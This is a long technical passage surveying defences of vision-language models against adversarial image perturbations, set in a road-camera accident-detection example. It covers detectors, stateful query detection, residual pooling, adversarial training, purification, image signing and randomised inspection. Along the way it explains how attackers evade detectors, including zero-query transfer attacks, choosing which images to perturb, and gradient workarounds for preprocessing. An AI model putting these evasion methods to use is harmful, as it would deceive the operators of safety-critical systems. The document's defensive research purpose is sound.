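Perturbations that people can't see often leave traces in the vectors a model computes. *GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang et al., 2026) measures how far an image's vector lies from the vectors of a batch of clean images. It compares four scores by the share of clean images each one flags when it catches 95% of the perturbed ones. The simplest score is the average distance to the ten nearest clean vectors. On ImageNet photographs and a CLIP model with a convolutional encoder, this score flagged 0.9% or 1.6% of clean images, depending on the attack. The results were much worse for an attack on ALBEF that targeted the representation in which the model merges image and text. At the same 95% detection rate, between 65% and 94% of clean images were flagged, depending on the score.

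Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, measure how similar each image is to 70 general text descriptions of animals, vehicles, people, scenes and other broad categories. They summarise the 70 similarities in 43 numbers, some of which measure how much the similarities change when the image is slightly shifted, blurred or changed in contrast. A small neural network uses these numbers to decide whether the image is clean. On CIFAR-10, it detected 92.85% of the images altered with a standard attack (PGD) while flagging 5% of the clean ones.

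Perturbations are often fragile, and *VALD* (Kadvil, Fares and Tal, 2026) uses this to detect attacks on models that answer in text. It makes ten versions of each image by cropping, masking, blurring or compressing it. These edits change a clean image's vector little but tend to change a perturbed image's vector a lot. If the vector changes too much, the model describes the original and all ten versions, and a second check looks for contradictions among the descriptions. The first check adds only 0.1 seconds to the 1.8 seconds the model needs for a caption, but the second takes about 18 seconds.

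The last column of the table shows the share of alarms that would be real if each detector performed just as well on 10,000 road images, 100 of them altered.

| Detector | Model tested | Altered images caught | Clean images flagged | Real share of alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadvil and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5 | 99.1–99.8% | 4.0% | 20% |
| Kadvil and colleagues | MiniGPT-v2 | 99.7–99.9% | 4.6% | 18% |
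| Kadvil and colleagues | Qwen3-VL | 91.2–98.7% | 7.0% | 12% |
| Vashagh and Razavi-Far | CLIP, CIFAR-10 | 92.9% | 5.0% | 16% |
| Hasanebrahimi and colleagues, simplest score | CLIP, ImageNet | 95% | 0.9–1.6% | 37–52% |
| Hasanebrahimi and colleagues, best score | ALBEF, ImageNet | 95% | 0.2–64.8% | 1–83% |

In most rows, the detectors miss few altered images, but the great majority of their alarms would be false. Kadvil and colleagues nevertheless report a precision of 1, meaning that every image their detector flagged was altered. This appears to be because their test sets contained only altered images, which makes false alarms impossible. According to *VLMShield* (2026), an earlier detector called MirrorCheck also raises false alarms, flagging between 7.94% and 10.59% of harmless inputs.

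These tests used a separate perturbation for each image, so the rates may not hold for a universal pattern. Park and colleagues found that universal patterns keep some of their effect when shifted, whereas per-image perturbations lose theirs. If universal patterns also keep more of their effect after cropping and blurring, a detector that checks whether the model's answers change under those edits will miss more of them.

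### When the attacker knows the detector

Most of these rates also assume an attacker who ignores the detector. For attackers who take the detector into account, researchers usually report AUC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen altered image a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 100%, and guessing gives 50%.

When Hasanebrahimi and colleagues let the attacker take the detector into account, the AUC of their nearest-neighbour score fell from 99.99% to 67.82% for CLIP on Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs. For ALBEF, it fell from 99.75% to 51.38%, barely better than guessing. The AUC of another score, which estimates how many dimensions the data has around an image's vector, stayed between 84% and 95% on MSCOCO. On Flickr30k, however, it fell as low as 31.56%, so the altered images looked more normal than the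 clean ones. The MSCOCO results for this score support their description of the detector as robust, but most of their other results don't.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far report average AUCs of 79.3% on CIFAR-10 and 83.8% on STL-10, another set of small photographs, against attackers who took their detector into account. Four distance-based detectors did worse under the same conditions, averaging between 64.8% and 75.2%. In the ordinary tests with the same type of encoder, Vashagh and Razavi-Far's detector had an AUC of at least 96.98% on both datasets.

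An AUC of 79.3% is of little use to someone who can tolerate few false alarms. If the scores of clean and altered images follow two bell curves of equal width, it corresponds to catching about 12% of altered images at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The same detector's AUC of 98.7% against the standard attack on CIFAR-10 corresponds to catching about 79%. The bell-curve assumption is only approximate, but for the standard attack it predicts 93% detection at a 5% false-alarm rate, close to the measured 92.85%.

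In these adaptive tests, the attacker had full access to the model and designed the attack to evade the detector. A road attacker with only surrogate models would probably do worse. A detection rate of 50% with 1% false alarms is therefore a reasonable middle case for the road example, though no one has measured it.

### Counting alarms

Suppose a detector flags 1% of clean images and 50% of altered ones. On a day with 10,000 images and no attack, it flags about 100, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10. If an attacker alters 100 of the images, the detector flags 50 of them and 99 of the remaining 9,900, for a total of 149. About a third of these alarms are real, and the total is about five standard deviations above normal, which is too many to be chance. If the attacker alters only 10 images, the detector flags 5 of them and about 100 others. That total of 105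 is only half a standard deviation above normal, well within daily variation.

| Images altered | Real alarms | False alarms | Real share | Standard deviations above normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 100 | 5% | 0.5 |
| 61 | 30 | 99 | 23% | 3.0 |
| 100 | 50 | 99 | 34% | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 90 | 85% | 49 |

If the detector catches a share d of altered images and flags a share a of clean ones, the excess in standard deviations is

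k(d − a) / √(n a(1 − a)).

A low false-alarm rate can matter more than a high detection rate. With the 92.85% detection rate and 5% false-alarm rate that Vashagh and Razavi-Far measured, 100 altered images produce an excess of 4.0 standard deviations. With the hypothetical detector, the excess is 4.9 standard deviations, even though it detects only half of the altered images, because its false-alarm rate is 1%.

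The formula also shows that the share of altered images is a poor measure of how well an attack is hidden. Altering 1% of the images gives an excess of 1.6 standard deviations if there are 1,000 images, 4.9 if there are 10,000 and 49 if there are a million. To remain equally hard to detect, the attacker can increase k only in proportion to √n. An attack with the 1% budget in *Image Triaging* may therefore go unnoticed in a small collection but be easy to detect in a large one.

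For the same reason, an attack that can't be detected on any single day can become detectable over time. Ten altered images a day add up to 1,000 among a million after 100 days, and the excess of flagged images reaches 4.9 standard deviations. But to notice this, the road authority would need to know its normal false-alarm rate to within a few hundredths of a percentage point, and a change in the weather could easily shift that rate by more. If fog raised it from 1% to 1.5%, the detector would flag 50 more clean images in a day, as many as an attack on 100 images adds.

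### Checking the flagged images

The count matters most when the road authority can't tell which alarms are real. If each camera keeps its own copy of every image, out of the attacker's reach, staff can compare that copy with any image the detector flags, and one altered image that gets flagged is enough to reveal the attack. With a detection rate of 50%, the chance that the detector misses all 10 altered images is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. Even a detector that caught 5% of altered images would reveal an attack on 10 images about 40% of the time, and an attack on 100 images more than 99% of the time. These figures assume that the detector's misses are independent, which may not be true of images that all carry the same pattern.

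Perturbing only a few images therefore protects an attacker well against a defender who only counts alarms, but poorly against one who can check the flagged images. Checking 105 images a day is a modest amount of work, but at the 7% false-alarm rate that Kadvil and colleagues measured for Qwen3-VL, there would be about 700 to check.

Each successful attack also leaves evidence, because it sends a crew to a road where there has been no accident. If the model normally raises 300 false accident reports a day, the daily count has a standard deviation of about 17, so 85 extra reports would be five standard deviations above normal, while nine would go unnoticed.

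The road authority can reduce false alarms by running the detector only on images to which the model answered "accident", since any successful altered image must be among them. With 85 successes and 300 ordinary errors, the detector would flag about 43 altered images and only 3 clean ones. If 9 of 10 altered images succeeded, it would flag four or five of them and the same 3 clean ones. In both cases, most of the alarms would be real. The actual results might be worse, because the detector may also make more errors on images that the model gets wrong. The method also misses altered images on which the attack failed, but these do no harm.

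### Comparing inputs with earlier inputs

An attacker who builds a perturbation by querying the victim model submits the same picture thousands of times with small changes. The series looks suspicious even though each input may look harmless. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed a detector for such series in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*. It uses a neural network to convert each query into 256 numbers, so that similar pictures get similar numbers. It then calculates the average distance from each new query to the 50 most similar earlier queries from the same account. If the average is below a threshold, the operator closes the account. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary images would trigger it.

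The detector was tested on a CIFAR-10 classifier against two trial-and-error attacks that received only the classifier's label. Both attacks always succeeded eventually, but with major drawbacks for the attacker.

| Attack | Average queries per success | Detections per success |
|---|---|---|
| NES | 325,200 | 6,377 |
| Boundary Attack | 14,720 | 288 |

In both cases, the detector raised an alarm about once every 51 queries. This is the maximum possible rate, because the detector needs 50 earlier queries for comparison and clears its record after each detection. An attacker who needed a new account after every alarm would have to open hundreds or thousands of accounts to alter a single image. When Chen and colleagues tested versions of NES designed to evade the detector, the successful attacks still triggered at least 100 detections on average.

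*Blacklight* (2020) objects that this detector catches only a small proportion of an attack's queries, so an attacker with enough accounts can continue. The figures above support this, since one alarm in 51 queries is about 2%. Blacklight instead compares short fingerprints of the images. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), defences of this kind have cut the success rate of leading trial-and-error attacks to as low as 0%. However, *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that several later attacks have evaded similarity-based detectors, including Blacklight, and proposes also checking how the model's answers change from one query to the next.

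Similarity between queries is an especially unreliable sign of an attack when the images come from fixed cameras. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) points out that harmless queries can also closely resemble one another and so cause false alarms. A camera that photographs the same empty road 100 times a day sends only near-copies. If the road authority applied the detector of Chen and colleagues to each camera without changing its threshold, every camera might set off about two false alarms a day, for a daily total of almost 200.

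Chen and colleagues state that stateful detection "by definition can not detect zero-query attacks", in which the attacker prepares the attack entirely on surrogate models. Image triaging is such an attack, and each altered image reaches the victim model only once. The 100 altered images show different roads at different times, so they resemble one another no more than clean images do. A detector that looks for similar images would be no more likely to flag 1,000 of them than 10.

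This weakens one of the main arguments for assuming a small attack budget. Mladenovic and colleagues justify that assumption partly by stateful detection, citing Chen and colleagues. But the attacker in Mladenovic and colleagues' experiments sends no trial queries, so a stateful detector would have no series of near-copies to find. Altering more images is still risky if a detector judges each image separately, because every altered image gives it another chance to detect the attack. If an attacker does query the victim model, the risk depends more on the number of queries per image than on the number of images.

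### One pattern shared by many images

A defender can also compare images with different contents, because the attacker adds the same δ to every altered image. The road authority could subtract a smoothed copy from each image to get a residual. This contains fine detail, camera noise and, in an altered image, the part of δ that remains after the subtraction. Averaging many residuals should cancel out the random parts and leave the shared pattern.

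An idealised calculation shows how powerful averaging the residuals could be. Suppose δ raises or lowers every pixel value by 12/255, all of it remains in the residuals, and the rest of each residual is independent random noise with a standard deviation of 10/255. Averaging 10,000 residuals reduces the noise by a factor of √10,000, to 0.1/255. If 100 of the images are altered, δ shifts the average at each pixel value by 12/255 × 100/10,000, or 0.12/255. That is 1.2 standard errors, which is too small to be convincing for a single pixel value, since chance alone produces a shift at least this large about 23% of the time.

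An image of 224 × 224 pixels with three colours, however, has N = 150,528 pixel values. The defender doesn't know in which direction δ changes each one, but can square the shifts and add them up. Without an attack, the sum of the squares, measured in standard errors, is about N and has a standard deviation of √(2N). A pattern that shifts every value by θ standard errors adds Nθ², so the excess in standard deviations is

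θ² √(N/2), where θ = 1.2k/√n.

With 100 altered images among 10,000, the excess is 395 standard deviations. It falls to three standard deviations at about 9 altered images. An attack on 10 images would therefore be detectable in principle, even though it caused no noticeable increase in alarms from the single-image detector. If the attacker kept using the same pattern for 100 days, the excess would reach three standard deviations at about 87 altered images in total, or less than one a day.

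Comparing residuals in pairs would be even more sensitive. Under the same assumptions, the residuals of any two altered images have a correlation of about 0.59, while the correlation for two clean images is typically only about 0.003 away from zero. Two altered images would therefore be enough for detection. A defender who already has the pattern δ would need only one, because they could compare each residual directly with δ. This is a real risk for an attacker who downloads one of the finished patterns that Huang and colleagues published.

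The assumption about the size of δ is fairly realistic. *VisInject* limits changes to 16/255 and reports a signal-to-noise ratio of about 25.2 decibels on all its test images. This corresponds to a typical change of 14/255, so most pixel values change by nearly as much as the limit allows. If the same proportion applied at a limit of 12/255, the number of altered images needed in the example would only rise from about 9 to about 10.

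The assumptions about noise are much less realistic. Neighbouring pixels have similar errors, partly because cameras process and compress their images, so the pixels provide less independent evidence. If the 150,528 values carried only as much information as 1,505 independent ones, the defender would need about 28 altered images instead of 9. The smoothing also loses evidence by removing the coarser parts of δ. This loss could be large, since some of Huang and colleagues' patterns resemble buildings.

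Each camera also has a fixed pattern, because some of its pixels are slightly more sensitive than others. Unlike random noise, this pattern doesn't shrink when the defender averages more images from the same camera. If its typical size is only 1/255 and it differs between the road authority's 100 cameras, it would leave a pattern of about 0.1/255 in the overall average, as much as the random noise does. Each day's sum of squares would then be double what random noise alone produces, and the test would give a false alarm.

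The road authority could remove the fixed patterns by subtracting the average from a day it knows to be clean. Even if this removed them completely, noise in the second average would raise the number of altered images needed for detection from 9 to about 12. In practice, some patterns would remain, because the edges of the same bridge or lamp post appear in every residual from a camera and change with the light. Comparing pairs of images from different cameras would avoid much of this problem, although cameras of the same model may share some processing artefacts.

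Researchers who search for messages hidden in images face a similar problem when the evidence in each file is too weak to be conclusive on its own. They combine the evidence across files, a method called pooled steganalysis. The detectors of Hasanebrahimi, Vashagh, Kadvil and their colleagues instead judge each image separately, so their results can't show how close a real system would come to the limit of 9 images. A useful test would insert a fixed pattern into a known number of images from real cameras and measure how many it takes for pooling to detect them.

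### Whether the easiest targets are also the easiest to notice

An attacker who chooses weakly textured images because they are easier to attack may also be choosing the images where people notice the perturbation most easily. In *VIP*, Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025) perturb photographs so that a vision-language model overlooks a chosen object, for instance to protect someone's privacy. They observed that the noise was easier to see in uniform regions than in highly textured ones.

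The observation is plausible, but the evidence is thin. It comes from a few example images, and Brachemi Meftah and colleagues did not ask people whether they could see the noise. They also computed a separate perturbation for each image and, in their main experiments, set no size limit. They did find that images altered without a limit scored higher on a standard measure of similarity to the original than images altered with a limit of 51/255 (0.893 compared with 0.804 for BLIP-2, where 1 means identical). They attribute the difference to texture, because a single limit for the whole image allows too much noise in flat areas.

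The conflict may be smaller than it appears. Object Texture Intensity, the measure that links weak texture to vulnerability, covers only the main object, while a person can notice a perturbation anywhere in the image. An image of a small, smooth car in front of dense trees has a low score, but the trees can help hide the perturbation. A foggy road has little texture anywhere, although grain from a cheap camera at night may hide a faint perturbation. The low-level statistics in *Image Triaging* may also favour images quite different from those with weak texture.

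A perturbation's visibility matters only if somebody looks at the image, and few people will look through 10,000 pictures of ordinary traffic. They are much more likely to look at an image that caused a crew to be sent to an empty road. The attack succeeded on these images, so if they have large flat areas, someone investigating the error may notice the pattern.

Automatic detectors could also benefit from the attacker's preferences. The road authority can rank the images itself and concentrate on those an attacker would probably choose. *Image Triaging* reports that a predictor trained on one attack method works almost as well for another. If that also holds for the road authority's cameras, it doesn't need to know which attack to expect. Suppose all 100 altered images are among the 1,000 that it ranks as most vulnerable. In this group, the single-image detector would flag 50 altered images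 and only 9 clean ones, an excess of almost 16 standard deviations instead of 5. With 10 altered images, the excess would rise from 0.5 to 1.6 standard deviations, which is still too little to stand out.

The gain from averaging residuals could be larger. If the 1,000 images were flat enough to halve the noise to 5/255, then 100 altered images among them would shift each pixel value by 7.6 standard errors instead of 1.2. Under the idealised assumptions, two altered images would be enough to reveal the pattern. The attacker could reduce the risk of detection by choosing less vulnerable images, but more attempts would then fail.

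## Defences against an attacker with limited access

Besides detecting altered images, the road authority can train the model so that the pattern works less often, process each image before it reaches the model, keep the attacker away from the images, or refuse to send a crew based on one answer alone. Most published defences change the model, and researchers have tested them mainly against attackers who can alter every image.

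### Training the encoder on altered images

In adversarial training, the developer repeatedly computes the perturbation that does the most harm to the current model and then adjusts the model to give the right answer anyway:

minimise over θ the average of [ max L(f(x + δ; θ), y) over |δ| ≤ ε ],

where θ stands for the model's weights. Doing this to a whole vision-language model is expensive, so most researchers fine-tune only the image encoder, usually CLIP's. TeCoA, the first such method (2023), used ImageNet's class names as the right answers.

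Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, found two faults in TeCoA. Training towards a fixed list of class names distorts the vectors of everything that is not on the list. TeCoA's loss also depends only on a vector's direction, so training can change its length, which the attached language model uses too. Their own method, FARE, needs no labels or text. It minimises

max ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖² over |δ| ≤ ε,

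where φ₀ is the original encoder and φ the new one. The altered image should get the vector that the original encoder gave the clean image. Since δ = 0 is one of the allowed perturbations, a small loss also means that clean images keep roughly their old vectors. The new encoder can therefore replace the old one inside LLaVA without any retraining of the rest. Fine-tuning took two passes through ImageNet, about 0.2% of the cost of training CLIP.

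Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, used far more computing power. They trained a new CLIP model, ΔCLIP, on altered images from the start, using web-scale data, which took about a week on a large cluster of Google's AI chips. They then trained LLaVA itself on images altered to make it predict the wrong next word. The table shows each LLaVA version's accuracy on VQAv2, a test of questions about photographs. The attacker had full access to the model and computed a new perturbation for every image.

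| Encoder in LLaVA | Clean images | Attack at 4/255 | Attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 71.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 61.8% | 31.3% | 22.4% |
| FARE | 66.4% | 30.5% | 20.7% |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8% | 59.6% | 41.1% |
| ΔCLIP, second stage at 8/255 | 69.5% | 61.0% | 52.4% |

FARE lowers accuracy on clean images by five points and still loses more than half of its correct answers at 4/255. ΔCLIP lowers clean accuracy slightly. In a separate comparison, it scored 75.9%, against 76.6% for an original CLIP that takes images of the same size. The table shows no such drop, but the original CLIP there is a smaller encoder than ΔCLIP and takes smaller images. The second stage helps mainly against larger perturbations and lowers clean accuracy by another five points.

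More recent fine-tuning methods have brought smaller gains. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) reintroduced text into training, in a richer form than class names. In *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) keep FARE's loss and add a second one, which pulls an altered image towards its own caption and away from the most similar wrong caption. Across 11 classification datasets, their encoder correctly classified 23.0% of images attacked at 4/255, compared with 21.6% for FARE. On clean images, it scored 57.4%, compared with 58.3% for FARE and 76.4% for the original CLIP. The gain of about one point is small compared with the 19 points of clean accuracy that this kind of fine-tuning removes. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) takes another approach and gives LLaVA a large encoder that has already had adversarial training.

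Most of these encoders were trained with perturbations limited to 2/255 or 4/255, while the universal patterns in earlier sections mostly used 12/255 or 16/255. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) provides some evidence that a larger limit in training helps against strong attacks. Raising the limit from 4 to 16 in its method, R-Adapt, increased LLaVA's accuracy under attack from 36.3% to 79.4% and reduced its clean accuracy from 100.0% to 98.3%. The test counted an answer as correct if it identified the main object, which is much easier than answering the questions in VQAv2, so these rates don't show that R-Adapt is better than ΔCLIP.

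### Robust encoders against a fixed pattern

The road attacker is weaker than the attackers in those tests because it uses one pattern for all images and has no access to the model. Huang and colleagues tested their universal patterns on two encoders adversarially fine-tuned at 2/255. The table compares the results with those of their strongest patterns on nine ordinary encoders. It shows average success rates for untargeted attacks, measured as before by the relative drop in accuracy.

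| What limits the pattern | Ordinary encoders | FARE | TeCoA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change to any pixel | 75.6% | 13.4% | 6.6% |
| Total change across the image | 89.7% | 58.3% | 27.0% |
| Area (a patch of any strength) | 96.0% | 96.2% | 95.8% |

Even fine-tuning that takes little compute works well against the kind of pattern discussed so far. Both encoders withstood most of the patterns, which were six times as large as the perturbations used in training. But the fine-tuning protects against little else. An attacker who can rewrite pixels can add a patch instead, and neither encoder defends against patches.

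This switch has a price for the attacker, because anyone who looks at the image afterwards can see a patch.

The rates behind these averages also differ widely between datasets. FARE's rate against the first kind of pattern was 5.9% on ImageNet, the dataset used to fine-tune it, but 33.0% on traffic signs. A road authority would need to test the encoder on its own footage.

Huang and colleagues did not report targeted patterns against these encoders. The closest evidence comes from a much stronger attack by Wang, Xie and colleagues, who computed a separate perturbation for each image to make LLaVA repeat an exact sentence. With perturbations of up to 4/255, the attack always worked with the original CLIP and never with a robust encoder. At 16/255, it worked 65.0% of the time with FARE, 26.7% with TeCoA and 3.3% (2 attempts out of 60) with the two-stage defence. Wang, Xie and colleagues suspect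 that TeCoA resists the attack better than FARE partly because LLaVA relies less on the image when it uses TeCoA, which makes it harder to control but also less useful.

### Changing the image before the model reads it

JPEG compression discards fine detail, where much of a perturbation's energy lies. Random resizing shifts and stretches the perturbation so that it no longer lines up with the encoder's patches. Purification uses a second model to make the image more like a typical clean photograph. All three leave the vision-language model unchanged.

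Defences that alter the input before it reaches the model have a poor record against attackers who expect them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked several such defences for image classifiers with full knowledge of how they worked. JPEG's rounding has no useful gradient, so they compressed the image but calculated the gradient as if compression had left it unchanged. For random resizing, they averaged the gradient over many random sizes. Both defences fell to 0% accuracy on ImageNet. PixelDefend, a purification method, fell to 9% on CIFAR-10.

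The road attacker can't inspect the authority's software but can apply the same idea to surrogate models by compressing and resizing the training images while building the pattern. UnivIntruder, described earlier, already rescales, rotates and shifts its images at random. Park and colleagues found that universal patterns keep some of their effect when shifted, which is another reason to expect little protection from resizing.

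Newer methods defend CLIP without retraining it. According to *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a perturbation can leave an image "falsely stable", so TTC adds a counter-perturbation to move it out of that state. AOM adds random noise, then searches for a path from the altered image's vector to a cleaner one. CLIPure aims for a purification step that also works on unfamiliar attacks. An attacker who knows about such a step could try to include it in the surrogate, as Athalye and colleagues did.

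Processing the image is most useful against an attacker who can't adapt. Someone who downloads a finished pattern has to rely on it surviving whatever processing the authority applies, and if they can't query the victim model, they can't test whether it does.

### Keeping the attacker away from the images

Signing a camera feed lets the server detect tampering, however small the perturbation. A chip in the camera computes a short fingerprint of each image, called a hash, and signs it with a secret key. The server recomputes the hash and uses the camera's public key to verify the signature. Changing even one pixel changes the hash, so nobody without the secret key can alter an image between the camera and the server's check without being detected. C2PA, an open standard backed by camera makers, software companies and news organisations, uses signatures similarly to record where a photograph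 came from and how people have edited it.

The signature has to cover the time and the camera's identity, or an attacker could replay last month's photograph of a real crash. The server also has to verify the signature immediately before the model reads the image, because malicious code in any software that handles the image between those two steps can still add the pattern.

Signatures don't help when the attacker controls the source. An attacker who has taken over a camera's software can add the pattern before the chip signs the image, and one who sticks a printed patch on a roadside sign gets a valid signature without touching the camera. In 2025, Nikon revoked the signing certificates for one of its cameras after a photographer got the camera to sign a picture it hadn't taken.

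Even so, signing takes away most of the attacker's choice. Without signing, an attacker who breaks into the server can pick the best 100 of 10,000 images to alter, whereas signing limits an attacker who has taken over one camera to that camera's 100 images. If the pattern works on 20% of images, a typical camera yields 20 false alarms, compared with 85 in the ranked attack, and they all come from the same camera, which the authority can disconnect.

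A public assistant can't use this defence in the same way, because it has to accept unsigned photographs from strangers.

### Asking for a second answer

Suppose the road authority sends a crew only if two successive images of a junction show an accident. Each false alarm then requires two altered images. If the rule requires m images to agree, an attacker who can alter k images can cause at most k/m false alarms. With k = 100 and m = 2, the limit is 50. If the pattern works on 85% of the chosen images, the attacker can expect about 36 false alarms when its success on one image in a pair is independent of its success on the other, and about 43 when it always works on both or neither. The second figure is more realistic because successive images of the same road are alike.

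The cameras in the example send an image only every 14.4 minutes, so waiting for the next one would delay help after a real crash. The authority could instead request a new image whenever an alarm comes in. This would stop an attacker who can alter only stored images, but malicious software that alters images as they arrive could add the pattern to the new one too. A second camera with a view of the same junction is a stronger check, since the attacker would need access to both feeds.

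However, requiring agreement makes it easier to hide a real crash, because one "no" cancels the alarm and the attacker has to alter only one of the two images. The authority can avoid this by having a person check whenever the answers disagree.

Sending the same image to a second model needs no extra camera, but it helps only if the two models make different mistakes. A pattern that fools each model on 20% of images will fool both on 4% if their errors are independent, but on 20% if they fail on the same images.

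Many vision-language models are likely to fail on the same attack because their image encoders are similar. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) notes that most large vision-language models use CLIP as their image encoder. Of the five models in *Exploiting Vision Encoder Vulnerabilities for Universal Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision-Language Models* (2024), two versions of LLaVA use CLIP, while InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 use the EVA-CLIP variant. Checking InstructBLIP's answer with MiniGPT-4 therefore adds a second language model but relies on the same kind of encoder. The fifth, Qwen2.5-VL, has its own encoder, but that also began with CLIP-style training. X-Transfer's success on nine unseen CLIP encoders suggests that a different encoder design alone is not enough to stop an attack from transferring.

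The two models' errors overlap more when the attacker chooses the images. *Image Triaging for Budget-Aware Universal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* found that vulnerability depends largely on the image, so images that rank high for one model probably rank high for another. Suppose the pattern fools the second model on 20% of all images but on 70% of the attacker's top hundred. If the two models' errors within that hundred are independent, about 60 false alarms get past both models. The authority would have expected only 17 based on the 20% average.

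A robust encoder may be a good choice for the second model. The authority could keep its ordinary model for all 10,000 images and use the robust one only for the few hundred that raise an alarm. The robust model's lower clean accuracy would then affect only those images, although a person would have to review each real crash it failed to confirm. No published study appears to have tested this arrangement against an attacker who selects images.

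### Checking the most attackable images first

The authority can rank the images itself, using the attacker's method. The method is meant for clean images, and some of the images the authority receives are already altered, but a faint pattern should barely change statistics such as average brightness. Measures of fine texture are less certain to stay the same.

Suppose the authority can check 500 of each day's 10,000 images, or 5%, by comparing them with the cameras' own copies before it acts on the model's answers. Checking an altered image prevents the false alarm and reveals the attack. Ranking the images matters only when the authority can't fetch every copy, for example because the cameras have slow connections. The attacker can alter 100 images, or 1%. The table gives invented success rates for a pattern that works on about 2,000 of the images.

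| Place in the ranking | Chance that the pattern works |
|---|---|
| 1–100 | 85% |
| 101–500 | 70% |
| 501–600 | 60% |
| 601–2,000 | 45% |
| 2,001–10,000 | 12% |

If the authority always checks the top 500 images, an attacker who doesn't know this alters the top 100 and gets caught at once. An attacker who does know alters the images ranked 501 to 600 instead. The success rate falls from 85% to 60%, but the attacker still causes 60 false alarms, and the authority finds nothing in its 500 checks. The rule would work much better if only a few hundred images were vulnerable, because the attacker would then have no good targets outside the top 500.

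Moving down the list is riskier for the attacker if their ranking differs from the authority's. If each of the attacker's 100 images has an independent 10% chance of being in the authority's top 500, the chance that none of them is in it is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 100,000. The attacker would have to move much further down to be safe. The authority therefore has good reason to keep its ranking method secret, but it shouldn't rely on secrecy, because *Image Triaging* found that a predictor trained on one attack also works well on another.

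Checking 500 images at random leaves the attacker no part of the ranking that is safe from checks. Each altered image has a 5% chance of being checked, so the chance of finding at least one of 100 is about 99.4%. But random checks prevent few false alarms on the day of the attack. The attacker can go back to altering the top 100 images and still cause about 81 false alarms.

Game theorists have studied this kind of problem since at least 1962, when Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation analysed an arms-control inspector who can make fewer inspections than there are chances to cheat. The standard answer in such inspection games is to choose at random, but with unequal probabilities. For example, the authority might be able to check only one of two images, where the pattern works 90% of the time on the first and 60% on the second. If the authority always checks the first, the attacker alters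 the second and succeeds 60% of the time. If it checks the first with 60% probability and the second with 40%, the attacker succeeds 36% of the time with either image (0.9 × 0.4 = 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36), so knowing the rule doesn't help.

For many images, the same reasoning gives the probability of checking an image as

c = 1 − v/s,

where s is the chance that the pattern works on it and v is the success rate that the authority leaves to the attacker. Images with s below v need no checks for this purpose. The authority chooses v so that the checks add up to the number it can afford.

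But if the authority used all 500 checks this way, it would never check an image below place 2,000, and the attacker could perturb images there with no risk of a check. Suppose it instead uses 400 checks on the top 2,000 images and spreads the other 100 at random over the remaining 8,000. The formula then gives v = 0.40, and the authority checks about 53% of the top 100, 42% of places 101–500, 33% of places 501–600 and 10% of places 601–2,000. The next table compares the rules when the attacker knows them.

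| Use of 500 checks | Where the attacker alters 100 images | False alarms | Chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 500, always | 501–600 | 60 | 0% |
| 500 at random | 1–100 | 81 | 99.4% |
| 400 weighted, 100 at random | Anywhere in the top 2,000 | 40 | Over 99.9% |
| 400 weighted, 100 at random | Below 2,000 | 12 | 72% |

The mixed rule is better than the fixed one in both respects. It is weakest against a patient attacker who alters ten low-ranked images a day. That attacker escapes a day's checks about 88% of the time, but causes only about one false alarm a day.

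The authority could publish these probabilities, as long as it keeps each day's draw secret. Michael Maschler showed in 1966 that an inspector can gain by announcing such a rule in advance, because the announcement can deter the other side from cheating. Los Angeles International Airport began using a similar method in 2007 to place its vehicle checkpoints, with random choices weighted by each target's importance.

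A check is less useful if a person only looks at the image instead of comparing it with a stored copy. The person sees ordinary traffic and cancels the alarm, but may assume the model is unreliable and never discover the attack.

### Reporting the worst-ranked images

The test results given above for robust encoders are all averages over randomly chosen images. The earlier example of a retrained model showed that such an average can halve while the success rate among an attacker's top 100 images stays the same.

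A paper on a defence should report the attack's success rate among the 1% and 5% of images that rank as most attackable, along with the average. Liang and colleagues already define success on a top-ranked share of images, and transferability at k is a similar measure. Both come from papers on attacks or attackability, though. Researchers who propose defences have little reason to adopt them, since the new figure would usually make their results look worse.

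Sample size is the main practical obstacle to comparing defences on the top 1% of images. Wang, Xie and colleagues attacked 500 random images from each dataset in their untargeted tests of LLaVA, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues attacked 1,000. The top 1% would be 5 or 10 images. If an attack succeeded on 8 of 10, the 95% Wilson interval would run from 49% to 94%, which is too wide to compare two defences.

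Attacking 10,000 images would solve this but would take ten times as much computation as attacking 1,000. With 100 optimisation steps per image, that is a million steps for each model and size limit. Schlarmann and colleagues save computation by running a faster attack first and using the slower one only on images where the first fails.

A solution that takes less compute is to rank all 10,000 images but attack only 1,000 of them, the top 100 and 900 chosen at random from the whole collection. The random group gives the average rate, to within about two percentage points if the true rate is 10%, and the top group gives the rate at a 1% attack budget. This attacks as many images as the larger of the two studies did, so the only added compute is for the ranking. Training a predictor on 5,000 images and three surrogates, each tested with and without the pattern, takes 30,000 model runs. An optimisation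 step takes about as much compute as three runs, so this adds roughly a tenth to the 100,000 steps of the attack. A universal pattern needs only one run per altered image, so the total would be much smaller and the ranking would make up most of it. Ranking by Object Texture Intensity would take even less compute.

A poor ranking would make a weak defence look strong. Suya and colleagues found that ordinary surrogates can be a bad guide to a robust model, so the predictor should learn from attacks on the defended model itself, which the evaluator has. The evaluator should also try several rankings and report the one that yields the most successful attacks, since a real attacker would want to use it.
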